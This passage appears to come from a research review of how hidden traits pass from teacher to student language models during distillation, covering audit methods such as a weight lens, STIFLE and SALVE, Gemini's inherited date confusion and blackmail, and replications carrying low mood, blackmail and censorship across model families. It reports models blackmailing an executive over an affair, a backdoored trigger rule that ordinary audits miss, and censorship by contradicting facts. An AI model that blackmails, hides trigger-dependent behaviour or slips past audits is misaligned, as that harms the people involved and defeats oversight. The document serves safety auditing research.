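Madl also tried comparing students trained at high and low numerical precision. In Pythia, storing the weights at low precision during training cuts the transfer of a word preference by about a factor of ten, so a large difference between the two students might expose a hidden trait. But the sycophantic student changed less between the two precisions than the placebos did, so the comparison did not expose its sycophancy.

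An auditor who suspected sycophancy could have found it by measuring agreement with false claims, as Madl did. Such checks miss habits that nobody has thought to test for, and some habits would be hard to find even if an auditor suspected them. In another experiment, the teacher refused requests marked as restricted, all harmless stand-ins, unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. Students learned this rule almost completely, although their training excluded the words that express acceptance or refusal. Ordinary questions would not reveal the rule.

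Madl tried to expose the hidden rule by optimising an artificial prompt to make each student comply without the trigger, hoping that a student with the rule would comply unusually easily. The Gemma student with the rule complied less often than clean students, with an early compliance score of 0.31 against their average of 0.78. A Qwen student with the same rule scored within the normal range.

### What a clean result is worth

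A check that works well on one model can mislead an auditor on another. In a one-billion-weight Pythia model, coverage had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting which of 50 words would transfer. In Qwen, its AUROC was 0.49, no better than guessing. Even in Pythia, coverage did not cause transfer, since giving the student a different base lowered its coverage without reducing transfer.

The word scan has the same weakness. It can rule out a strong preference for one word, but not a rule that depends on a trigger. Running every check together does not solve this, because they can all miss the same trait. Madl has no test an auditor could use to predict which route a trait from a new teacher would take.

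Madl concludes that, for unknown habits, the main thing left to examine is the training pipeline (the teacher, the data and the training objective). This supports keeping provenance records, but the conclusion is based on the failure of the other methods. Madl did not test whether an auditor who knew the teacher's identity would have found the sycophancy or the trigger.

The experiments also differ from commercial training. The largest model in the word tests had 6.9 billion weights, and the sycophancy tests used models of one to four billion weights and about 20 facts. Excluding selected words from the error is a laboratory technique. The sycophancy prompts contained the kind of factual claim that elicits sycophancy, so the result is not evidence that sycophancy passes through unrelated data. Madl leaves that question open, and treats the failed checks as failures of those particular methods,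 not as proof that detection is impossible.

A check after training can miss a hidden trait. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) cites work by Lamerton and Roger on a model fine-tuned to have a narrow secret loyalty. Audits that could only question the model largely failed to find it.

### Looking at the change in the weights

Later in 2026, Amjith and colleagues had more success by examining how training had changed a student's weights. Their "weight lens" takes the internal representation of each of 12,688 English words and measures how strongly the student's LoRA update points in that direction. The highest-scoring word is the guess at the trait. They tested the method on 30 students whose teachers had six different preferences. When they limited the candidates to 30 possible answers, the correct one was in the top three for every student. The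 method needs the base model and the update but not the training data. It can find only traits that a word or short phrase describes, so it might miss a tendency to behave differently after a trigger.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* proposes STIFLE, a method that needs no list of candidate words. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each of several datasets, all written by the same teacher but for different tasks. A trait should change every copy by about the same amount, whereas a skill such as coding should matter more for some datasets than for others. STIFLE therefore favours directions in which the average change is large compared with its variance.

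Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along a trait's direction, and by 6, 0 and 3 along a skill's. The skill has the larger average, 3 against 1, but also the larger variance, 6 against about 0.0067. Dividing the average by the variance gives 0.5 for the skill and 150 for the trait. The auditor then exaggerates the resulting direction in a model and looks for changes in what the model writes.

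This method recovered animal preferences in Qwen without any labels. However, it always returns some direction, even when no trait exists, and it assumes that the trait affects all the datasets consistently. It also requires several datasets known to come from one teacher. If a developer had pooled answers from several models, an auditor would first need a record of which model wrote which answers.

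### Recovering a trait from the data as text

A check on the data could warn a developer before training begins. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the gradients produced by a steered teacher's data correlate with the steering vector. They consider this promising for auditing data, although a direct comparison would require a suspected vector.

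Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the trait in words. Their method, SALVE, relies on the fact that if a teacher model wrote number lists under a prompt about loving cats, then on average no other prompt makes those lists more probable under the same model. The prompt that best predicts the data should reveal the trait, but there are far too many possible prompts to try them all.

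SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 trainable vectors and adjusts them so that the model predicts the dataset better, without changing the model's weights. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt, which often produces a description of the vectors in ordinary language. These descriptions are unreliable, so SALVE builds one sentence by sentence and keeps the versions that best help the model predict a sample of the data.

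Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times for each of four animals, using the same Qwen model that had written the number lists. SALVE named the correct animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One recovered prompt described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method in which the model also describes trained vectors succeeded in 17 runs, while seven other prompt-search methods never named the animal. Each SALVE run took about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU.

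SALVE also worked when only part of the dataset came from the biased teacher. As Hu and colleagues raised that share, the animal's name began to appear in recovered prompts at about the same share at which students began to prefer the animal. In two Llama models, SALVE found the animal even though students trained in the usual way barely changed. Hu and colleagues got the Llama students to acquire the preference by adding 16 meaningless tokens to their system prompt, or by training only the layer that turns input tokens into vectors. So a dataset that seems harmless with one training method may pass on a trait with another.

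When the teacher had a learned steering vector instead of a prompt, SALVE's success rate at naming the animal fell sharply, to 22 of 108 runs. In another 36 runs, one of its candidate texts named the animal, but it selected a different text, usually because a more generic prompt predicted the data better. This result is probably more relevant to commercial teachers, whose habits come from training rather than a secret instruction. Some of these datasets had little effect on students, so not every miss would have mattered, but failing to find a trait is weak evidence that a dataset has none.

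SALVE gave better results on preference data. Hu and colleagues chose 25,000 of 740,000 answer pairs by how well they agreed with a prompt to be sycophantic, and did the same with a prompt to be evil. They ran SALVE with five models, four of them unrelated to the one used for the selection. Another model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about what training on the data would do. On average, at least one guess was right 62% of the time for sycophancy and 74% for the evil prompt. When the pairs were chosen at random, the guesses almost never included either trait. Individual runs ranged from no correct guesses to a perfect score, so an auditor would need to repeat the search several times.

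SALVE requires the dataset and a model whose weights and gradients are available, which is far more than most outside auditors receive. It does not require the teacher's name, a trained student or any idea of the trait, so it could partly make up for not knowing the teacher when a developer has a dataset of unknown origin. But it returns a few sentences that may describe only the data's most prominent effect, whereas an auditor who can run the teacher can test it for any trait.

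SALVE also does not reliably identify the teacher. With OLMo-3-7B and randomly chosen preference pairs, two of the three recovered prompts began "You are DeepSeek R1". The pairs came from a collection published in 2024, before DeepSeek R1 existed. The Allen Institute had used DeepSeek R1's answers to train Olmo 3, so the name probably came from the model used to run the search, not from the pairs.

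## Gemini's date confusion and blackmail: changing the teacher against deleting the data

In June 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that two unwanted traits in the company's Gemini model barely changed after the team deleted hundreds of training examples that showed them. Both traits disappeared when the team kept the prompts from those examples and replaced only the answers with another model's. The team calls such traits hereditary, because a student model takes them from its teacher's answers and filtering fails to remove them.

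The team looked for the cause in SFT because of an earlier result of its own. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had pretraining and Gemini's usual SFT but no reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model scored similarly on tests of cheating at programming tasks, unsafe answers, needless refusals and choices in moral dilemmas. The team had not expected this, and warns that the finding may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

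### Three traits and how the team scored them

The first trait is negative emotion. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models a task, such as an arithmetic puzzle with no solution, and then rejected every answer. Google's Gemma 3 27B apologised at length, insulted itself and sometimes pleaded incoherently. In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of its responses scored 5 or more on a ten-point frustration scale, compared with less than 1% for every non-Google model. The Gemini study used a version of this test in which another model graded the intensity of the emotion from 0 to 10, and the score is the average of those grades.

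Date confusion means that the model expresses doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year is 2026. The team used 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and a grader model counted the share of responses that contained such doubt.

The team measured blackmail with a modified version of an Anthropic scenario, which the team describes as highly contrived. A model that handles a company's email finds evidence of an executive's affair, which it could use as leverage to influence a decision. The score is the share of runs in which a grader model judged that the tested model had used the affair as leverage.

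All three scores depend on the grader. Soligo and colleagues checked theirs by having a second model re-grade 260 responses, and 78% of the new scores fell within one point of the old ones. That is reassuring for a ten-point scale of emotion, but the check didn't measure how reliably a grader recognises a veiled threat or doubt about a date.

### Exchanging one part of the training at a time

The method, which the team calls post-training diffing, compares a training pipeline that produces a model with the trait against one that produces a model without it. The team used the pipelines for Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3, which differ in their base models, prompts and answers, to try to find out which of these differences mattered.

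The team drew 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's SFT data and used the same prompts in four training sets. One set kept Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. For the other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1, each answered every prompt once. The team then trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. The students share their starting weights and prompts, so any consistent difference between them must come from the answers.

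The comparison between Olmo's answers and Gemini's separates three possible sources of a trait:

| Source of the trait | Flash trained on Olmo's answers | Flash trained on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, which SFT leaves untouched | Trait present | Trait present |
| Something found only in Gemini's own SFT data | Trait absent | Trait absent |
| The teacher's answers | Trait absent | Trait present |

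Deleting answers is a poor way to test the last possibility if many of them teach the same thing. Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 answers that encourage doubt about dates, and any 500 of them are enough to teach the student that doubt. A developer who deletes 1,000 will see no change and may wrongly conclude that those answers were harmless. Deleting nearly all 5,000 would reveal the effect, but it would also leave a smaller, different set of prompts, which the student might overfit.

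Swapping avoids this because the team can replace any number of answers, up to all 10,000, while keeping the prompts the same. It also changes the student more than deletion does, because it adds another model's behaviour where deletion would leave nothing. The team compares swapping to activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another instead of setting them to zero.

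### Two traits follow the teacher and one mostly does not

Date confusion and blackmail matched the bottom row of the table. Gemini 3 Flash had both traits after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not after training on Olmo's. Kimi's and GLM's answers did not pass the traits on the way Gemini's did. Across the three named teachers, students scored higher when their teachers did.

Olmo's answers alone would have been a weak comparison for date confusion, because Ettinger and colleagues had removed examples that mentioned date cutoffs. The remaining answers might therefore contain unusually little doubt about dates, whichever model wrote them. Kimi and GLM generated new answers to the same prompts, so their results make it unlikely that Olmo's filters explain the difference.

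A model can also avoid blackmail simply by failing to notice the opportunity. If a model has to notice it before acting, the overall rate is a product:

blackmail rate = (share of runs in which the model notices the opportunity) × (share of those in which it takes it)

Olmo 3 almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its lack of blackmail probably reflects limited ability, and the Flash students are more informative. The one trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the others, but it was also the least likely to use it once it had noticed. Olmo's answers seem to have made the student less inclined to blackmail as well as less likely to notice the opportunity.

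The teacher's score poorly predicted the size of the effect in its students. Teachers expressed more doubt about the date than their students did, but blackmailed less often. An auditor who tested only the teacher would have correctly identified which students to worry about, but would have overestimated their date confusion and underestimated how often they blackmailed.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) found a similar mismatch with an ordinary skill. It also trained students on identical prompts answered by different teachers. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark, but its student was the weakest, at 19.7. That student had picked up Kimi-K3's habit of reasoning at length without matching its performance.

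Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's own SFT data with Olmo's prompts, and then varied little between teachers. Google DeepMind concluded that much of it comes from something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts, but did not investigate further. Those prompts may leave the right response to criticism unclear, or include frustrating tasks to which Gemini gave frustrated answers.

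The Olmo prompts may also give a teacher few chances to show this trait. Mathematics, science and code make up about 70% of Olmo's SFT mix, while Soligo and colleagues found that distress builds up under repeated rejection, with Gemma's average score rising from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. But *Open distillation of hereditary traits* reports that Gemma's low mood passed to an unrelated student through prompts from the same mix, so a shortage of suitable prompts cannot be the whole explanation.

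Pretraining also seems to contribute to Gemini's negative emotion. After training on the same Olmo data, Gemini 3 Flash still expressed significantly more negative emotion than Olmo did. But Soligo and colleagues found little difference between the base models of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo when each continued a partly written answer, and they traced Gemma's distress to its later training. Gemma and Gemini are different models, so both findings may be right. The word "hereditary" fits date confusion and blackmail better than negative emotion, at least for Gemini.

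### A few hundred answers out of ten thousand

To find out which answers mattered, the team trained Flash on mixtures of Gemini's answers and Olmo's. It began by choosing at random which model's answer to use for each prompt. If every answer contributed equally, the score would follow a straight line:

score = *O* + *p*(*G* − *O*)

Here *p* is the share of answers from Gemini, and *O* and *G* are the scores after training only on Olmo's answers or only on Gemini's. Date confusion followed the line closely. Blackmail was noisier, and a smaller share of answers from Gemini seemed enough to produce it.

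The team then selected prompts that it guessed might matter. A grader picked those where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date (734 of the 10,000), involved role-play (540), refused the request (210), or mentioned that the model might be in a simulation (2,327). Another set contained 89 refusals to prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of safety prompts in Olmo's data. For most of these sets, the team either swapped the answers or deleted the examples.

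The 734 prompts with dates had the same effect on date confusion as the 540 with role-play had on blackmail:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |

These effects are far larger than the straight line predicts. Suppose a model trained on Gemini's answers shows date confusion in 40% of its responses, and one trained on Olmo's shows it in none. Replacing 734 of Gemini's answers with Olmo's leaves about 93% of the data from Gemini, so the line predicts a score of about 37%. In the experiment, the trait went away. Deleting the same 734 examples also removes Gemini's answers to them, but it had almost no effect.

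Google DeepMind describes these sets as both sufficient and necessary for the traits. Gemini's answers to them produced the trait even when all the other answers came from Olmo, so "sufficient" is fair. But "necessary" is too strong, because the other 9,266 answers from Gemini produced date confusion by themselves.

The second and third rows probably differ because a swap removes the teacher's answers about dates and also gives the student 734 examples of a model that handles dates normally, while deletion only removes the answers. After deletion, the student must still respond when a document says 2026, and it can only generalise from how Gemini behaves on everything else. So a successful swap doesn't prove that the trait came from the swapped prompts. Good examples on those prompts may have overridden a tendency that comes from throughout the dataset.

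This is still a practical remedy for a developer, though it requires a second teacher without the trait and some idea of where to use it. The right place was not obvious for blackmail, because someone searching the training data for it might not have thought to look at role-play. The team explains the result by Gemini's tendency to role-play, which makes it treat the scenario as a part to act out. Conmy reports that they found the connection by testing portions of the SFT data separately and noticing that one with a lot of role-play had a large effect.

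Role-play probably doesn't fully explain the blackmail either. Nearly every set of prompts the team tried affected it, especially when the team added a few of Gemini's answers to Olmo's data. Even the 89 refusals from WildGuardMix, less than 1% of the training set, increased blackmail. Safety prompts often ask a model to play a character, so this set may overlap with the role-play prompts. But the team thinks many different parts of Gemini's data can cause blackmail. For date confusion, no other set had more effect than its size would predict.

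### Why the filter fails

The team began with seven possible explanations for why filtering fails, and the teacher swaps make some of them unlikely for date confusion and blackmail. Gemini 3 Flash loses both traits when it trains on other models' answers, which is evidence against the explanation that pretraining fixes the trait whatever SFT data follows. Two other explanations were that the prompts leave the desired behaviour unclear, or that they encourage odd behaviour whatever the answers are. Neither can explain why the same 10,000 prompts had different effects with different teachers, though both remain plausible for negative emotion.

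The remaining explanations all concern the answers. The simplest is that the filter misses mild examples. A grader may catch an outright claim that 2026 is in the future but overlook a slightly sceptical remark, and thousands of such remarks could add up. This explanation fits the evidence that date confusion rose smoothly as Gemini's share grew and persisted after the filter's deletions.

However, the date filter selected every prompt where either model's answer mentioned a date, not only those where an answer expressed doubt. It is hard to express mild doubt about the year without mentioning a date, so unless the grader missed many dates, the mild examples must show something less specific, such as a habit of treating the user's premises as invented. The closest set the team tried was the 2,327 prompts where an answer mentioned a possible simulation, and swapping those affected date confusion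 no more than expected for that many prompts.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a different explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, which sets out a way to predict how training generalises. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training narrows down which of them the assistant is. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training a model to write insecure code, for instance, can make it express a wish to harm people, because both behaviours fit a malicious character. If the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers are no longer a sign of malice, and the wider harmful behaviour does not appear.

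On this view, deleting a few hundred answers fails because the thousands that remain still reflect the same character. Google DeepMind considers two versions. In the first, the student has already learned about Gemini during pretraining, and a few cues in the SFT data lead it to adopt Gemini's character, with all of Gemini's known habits. The team doubts this because the three traits would then probably rise and fall together, and they do not. In the second, the student infers the character from the SFT answers. The random mixtures and the many routes to blackmail fit this version, but the team calls the mixtures only mild evidence for it. Mild examples of the traits in the data would produce much the same results, and the team could not tell the two explanations apart.

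A companion project by Rosser and Lee, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, offers some support for the idea of a character. They trained an Olmo model on 25,000 examples and tried to remove seven behaviours, among them a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored every example with a judge model and with several methods based on the model's activations or gradients. Deleting the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores rarely worked better than deleting the same number at random. The only clear exception was refusing harmful requests. Training on coding problems alone still gave the model a liberal lean and a tendency to present both sides of an argument.

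Their filtering methods were strong enough to work in a test where half of 12,000 examples contained risky financial advice. The judge model deleted 6,000 examples, including 5,837 of the bad ones, and the rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions fell from 18.7% to zero. Filtering can therefore work when a distinct and recognisable set of examples causes the behaviour.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of their seven behaviours were already present before SFT, because Olmo's earlier training includes assistant-style text. SFT would then only bring out an assistant the model had already learned to imitate. This explanation does not fully fit Gemini, where date confusion and blackmail depended on which model wrote the SFT answers, so filtering may fail in the two models for different reasons. Rosser and Lee also trained with LoRA on only about 1% of Olmo's SFT examples, and a full run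 might give different results.

### The case against subliminal learning

Google DeepMind gives two reasons to doubt the last of the seven explanations, subliminal learning. First, the effect normally needs a shared initialisation, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the base model of Gemini 3 Flash have different ones. Second, students had less date confusion than their teachers but blackmailed more, whereas the team would expect simple copying to produce a more direct match.

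The first reason is fairly strong, since preferences hardly passed even between Qwen models of different sizes in the number-list experiments. The second is weaker, because students' scores in those experiments were often far from their teachers' scores.

The swaps provide another reason, which the team does not mention. If the signal were spread evenly through Gemini's answers, replacing 734 of them would leave more than nine tenths of it. A hidden signal could survive in the remaining answers while the new examples suppressed its effect on questions about dates, but even then the visible content of the answers would largely decide whether the trait appears.

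Different initialisations still do not rule out every kind of hidden signal. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an experiment in which a teacher, prompted to have a certain sentiment, passed it to models from other families through an ordinary instruction dataset. The sentiment still transferred when the researchers paraphrased the whole dataset. Conmy questions whether the experiment's filters caught indirect references, such as mentions of rain in a dataset meant to exclude references to London. If they did not, the transfer is another case of mild examples getting past a filter.

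Gemini's traits passed to a student with different initial weights, so an auditor tracing a trait would not need to know whether the teacher and student shared a base model before considering the teacher's habits as a possible source.

### How far others can check the result

Google DeepMind published the study as an informal research update and called the results preliminary. Each mixture seems to have had a single training run, which matters most for blackmail, where the scores were noisy. The training sets were also small, with ten thousand examples each, less than half a percent of the number in Olmo's SFT data. A few hundred good answers about dates might have less effect among the many other examples in a full-sized mix.

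The graders are a further weakness because they both chose the prompts and scored the students. They flagged 2,327 prompts as leading to talk of a possible simulation, a surprising number for a mix made up mostly of mathematics and code. A lenient grader may have counted answers that merely discussed simulating something. In its earlier report on SFT, the team warned that many of the problems its graders flagged in user logs were probably false alarms. Such errors would make the selected sets less accurate, but they could hardly produce the sharp difference between swapping the teacher and deleting the data.

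Outsiders have had trouble finding date confusion. Conmy gave 64 documents dated 2026 to each of eleven Gemma and Gemini models, including the released Gemini 3 Flash, and a grader found no doubt about the year in any response. The test could have missed rare date confusion, because a model that doubts the date in 2% of its responses would have about a 27% chance of showing no doubt in 64 attempts. Conmy also did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro. A commenter on Google DeepMind's report got Gemma models to question the date, but they did so only slightly more than a Qwen model. The commenter asked the team to publish some of its 800 prompts.

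The blackmail result is easier to check because other models show the trait and the scenario is public. The same contrast between deleting and replacing answers has since appeared with models anyone can download.

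## Low mood, blackmail and censorship carried between unrelated model families

In *Hereditary Weights*, Conmy tried to reproduce hereditary traits without Gemini's training pipeline. A teacher with a known trait answers about 20,000 prompts from the Olmo mix that Google DeepMind also drew on. Conmy then trains a student from a different developer on the answers with LoRA, usually in a single pass, and tests it for the trait. He repeats the training after deleting suspect examples or having another model answer their prompts. He has put 77 of the resulting adapters and models online.

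### Gemma's distress in a milder form

The first teacher was Gemma 3 27B, which berates itself when users keep rejecting its answers. The student was the base model of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. Conmy tested the student with the rejection conversations that Soligo and colleagues devised. A judge model picked out the most negative passage in each of the student's turns and rated it from 0 to 10. The student's score is the average of these ratings. An apology for repeatedly failing rates 1 or 2, while "Why is my brain struggling?" rates 5 or 6.

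Conmy deleted every example in which a judge found any negative emotion, 1,011 of the 20,000. The student still averaged 0.68, mostly from turns rated 1 or 2, so it was much calmer than Gemma. There were exceptions. One student, trained for twelve passes over the filtered data, wrote "I am losing my mind".

With an average this low, any teacher's answers might have had the same effect. Base models show some distress even without a teacher. Soligo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's base model averaged about 1.5 when it continued replies that had already turned emotional. Conmy therefore trained another Qwen student on answers from Llama 3.1 70B, and Gemma's students scored well above it. The gap remained when he divided each student's total by the length of its replies, so it was not simply due to Gemma's students writing more.

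A stricter filter barely helped. Conmy had the judge read the data three times and deleted everything that any reading flagged. This roughly doubled the deletions, to 1,988, but the score fell only to 0.63, and the ranges across training runs overlapped. Of the 977 extra examples, 93% were never rated above 2 in any reading. If mild examples explain why the trait persists, they must be too faint for the judge to rate even 1 out of 10 in three attempts. That is possible, particularly as the same judge did all three readings and would tend to miss the same things each time, but a developer could hardly filter such examples out.

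Supplying better answers worked much better on Gemma itself. Soligo and colleagues collected 280 frustrated replies to number puzzles, paired each with a calm reply to the same question, and trained Gemma on the pairs with DPO. The share of its replies rated 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.3%, including on other kinds of question. The team got the calm replies from Gemma too, by adding reassuring remarks to the prompts and keeping only replies rated 0 or 1. So a developer may not always need a second teacher to get good replacement answers, though nobody has tried this on a student of Gemma's.

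### Whether the student takes itself for Gemma

A student might turn despondent because training makes it identify as Gemma, and its pretraining data described Google's models as despondent. Qwen's base model came out in late February 2026, before Soligo and colleagues published their paper, but its pretraining data could have included news reports from 2025 about Gemini's crises of self-worth.

Student models pick up their teachers' names from ordinary answers. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* describes training the base model of Olmo 3 32B on answers to 1,000 everyday questions, with every mention of a model or laboratory removed. The model identified as Claude in 52.8% of tests after training on Claude Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 2.8% after training on answers written by people. This is probably because pretraining data now contains a lot of text by named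 chatbots, so a base model already associates Claude's style with Claude's name. Rewriting Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three chat models tested.

To check whether this explained the low mood, Conmy deleted every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma, DeepMind or a few related names, then retrained the student. It stopped identifying as Gemma but was just as despondent. This rules out the simplest version of the idea, but the student could still have inferred a despondent character from Gemma's answers without attaching a name to it, as the theory of Marks and colleagues would allow.

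A student can also adopt its teacher's name without adopting the teacher's behaviour. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that a large Qwen chat model identified as Claude in 40.3% of tests after training on Claude's answers. When asked about Taiwan, it still called the island an inalienable part of China in all five samples, while Claude hedged every time. The experiment used one training run per setting, but it is a good reason not to rely on asking a student which model it is. The answer may reveal little about what else the student has learned, and later training can suppress it.

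### Blackmail reached one student out of three

Gemma 4 31B was the teacher for blackmail. Conmy used a version of Anthropic's scenario in which the model has a goal to serve American interests and the company's plans conflict with that goal. Gemma blackmailed the executive in nearly every run.

The student, Nemotron 3 Super, an NVIDIA model with 120 billion weights, learned to do the same. Unlike the Qwen student, it was already a trained assistant. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 test runs (5%) before the experiment and in 116 of 450 (26%) after training on Gemma's answers. The rate ranged from 21% to 31% across its three training runs. Almost all of the increase depended on the conflict of goals, and the original Nemotron never blackmailed without that conflict.

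Conmy then found 844 prompts, about 4% of the total, that seemed to involve role-play. He either deleted these examples or had Qwen3.5 9B answer the prompts, since that model blackmails in only 2% of runs.

| Training data for the Nemotron student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None (original Nemotron) | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play examples deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

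Deleting the examples made no difference, while swapping the teacher on the same prompts removed about four fifths of the increase in blackmail. This closely matches what Google DeepMind found in Gemini, but with models from three other families. The match is imperfect because the student still blackmailed somewhat more than the original Nemotron. Gemma's other answers may account for the rest, since many parts of Gemini's data seemed able to cause blackmail.

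The same teacher did not pass blackmail to the Qwen base model. That student blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs, with 90 runs in each condition. In one transcript, it dismissed the emails about the affair as personal and sent a single message about the company's strategy. Nemotron more often considered using the affair, even in runs where it decided not to.

Conmy first guessed that a base model lacks the practice with tools and written reasoning that the scenario requires. He now doubts this, because both students engaged with the situation and used the email tool inconsistently. Nemotron is also far larger, and it started with a slight tendency to blackmail that training could amplify. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences.

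The second failure, with Llama 3.2 3B, is less informative. This model supports neither the scratchpad nor the email tool, so Conmy had to imitate both in plain text. In the first attempt, the student wrote up to 80 emails in the voices of all the characters and never acted as itself. A revised prompt stopped that, but 28 of 60 replies broke down into gibberish. One run in 30 counted as blackmail. Conmy concludes that the student was mostly too small to handle the scenario, rather than that it had learned Gemma's habits and declined to blackmail.

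An auditor who knew only that Gemma 4 had taught all three students would have predicted blackmail in each, but only one showed it. Knowing the teacher was a good reason to test the students for blackmail, but it wasn't enough to tell which of them had picked it up.

### Denying facts about China

The third trait is political censorship, which many open models from Chinese developers show. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from 90 questions on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers collected more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had Gemini 3 Flash verify them. For a question about which symbols people in China use to remember Tiananmen, the facts include candles and the Goddess of Democracy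 statue. A grader decides whether the tested model's answer mentions each fact, leaves it out or contradicts it.

Conmy's "lie rate" counts only contradictions, so a refusal doesn't raise it. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that an earlier Qwen model had answered badly, so the test is good for comparing models but overstates how often Qwen misleads people in general.

Conmy's teacher model was the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B, which had a lie rate of about 44%. Qwen's base model already showed a good deal of censorship, so he used the base model of Llama 3.2 3B as the student. Before training, Llama contradicted about 1% of the facts. After training on Qwen's answers to the Olmo prompts, it contradicted about 35%, even though Conmy had removed the 4 examples in 20,000 that a classifier flagged as sensitive about China.

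Some of that rise could be ordinary error. An untrained base model does not answer questions the way an assistant does, and a small model that has just learned to answer confidently may contradict facts it never knew. Still, the student's answers changed a great deal, even though the classifier found only 4 examples to remove among 20,000. If Qwen's censorship is the cause, it must show in answers on other subjects. Early follow-up work by Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente points to more general political content, which a filter for China would not remove.

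Conmy next wrote 660 new prompts about China and added them to the original 20,000, making up about 3% of the data. When Qwen answered the new prompts, the student's lie rate rose to 48%, slightly above the teacher's. When Gemma 3 27B answered them truthfully, the rate fell to about 5%. The other 20,000 answers came from Qwen in both cases.

Conmy calls this result unsurprising, and it is weaker evidence than the role-play swap. The new prompts cover the same subjects as the test, so the student may have learned facts and positions directly from the answers. He compares such repairs to whack-a-mole, because 660 honest answers about China fix the behaviour on those subjects but leave the underlying cause in place. Training the student on honest answers about Tiananmen might not change its behaviour on a subject the prompts left out.

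A developer who replaces a teacher to avoid one bad habit may introduce another. Gemma 3, the honest teacher here, passed on its low mood in the first experiment, and Qwen3.5 9B, the safe teacher for role-play, is the source of the censorship. A record of the training data should therefore list the replacement teacher as well as the original.

The language of a test can also affect the result. Conmy found that MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, was surprisingly honest in English but much more censored when he translated the questions into Mandarin. An auditor who tested it only in English could wrongly approve it as a teacher.

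### Students that stayed uncensored

CTGT, a San Francisco company, reached the opposite conclusion after training an American model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reported that the finding undercut official fears about Chinese models spreading Beijing's views. CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posting as cgorlla, gave more detail on a programmers' forum in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*.

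CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the famine in Soviet Ukraine. This separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores differed by 45 points between the Chinese and non-Chinese subjects. Every student's gap stayed within one point of the gap in the model it started from.

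CTGT used a few hundred finance examples, while Conmy used 20,000 answers on all sorts of subjects. CTGT also trained the student on only about 100 tokens after each point where its reasoning had gone wrong. That student, gpt-oss-120b, was a finished assistant with settled ways of answering political questions, whereas Llama's base model had none. Several forum readers objected that nobody should expect censorship to pass through finance problems. Gorlla replied that most companies do this kind of narrow training. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the broader claim that censorship fails to pass from Chinese teachers.

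DeepSeek trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights to reason like DeepSeek R1. This student stated falsehoods far less often than R1, possibly because Llama was uncensored to begin with, so Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their main tests. But Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that it refused to discuss criticism of the Chinese Communist Party, often without its usual reasoning. So a student may take on refusals more readily than false statements, and testing for only one of them would give a misleading result. DeepSeek has not released the training data, so outsiders can't tell whether the refusals came from R1's answers to political questions or to unrelated ones.

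Perplexity, an American company, later trained that model further to remove the censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the removal held up at full precision, but refusals in line with the Party's positions returned when they stored the model's weights at lower precision. The extra training had apparently hidden some of the censorship without removing it.

Casademunt and colleagues also changed the teacher while keeping the questions fixed. Training censored Qwen models on Alpaca, a standard set of chat questions and answers, made them more honest. The improvement disappeared when the models were trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to the same questions. Honesty fell below its starting level according to the paper's main text, but ended close to that level according to the appendix. Either way, the models were less honest after training on a censored teacher's ordinary answers than after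 training on the original ones.

### How well an unrelated student rules out a hidden signal

The case against subliminal learning here rests mainly on number-list experiments, such as those by Liu and colleagues, in which preferences hardly passed between model families. Other researchers have reported engineering transfer across families, though Conmy questions how they filtered their data.

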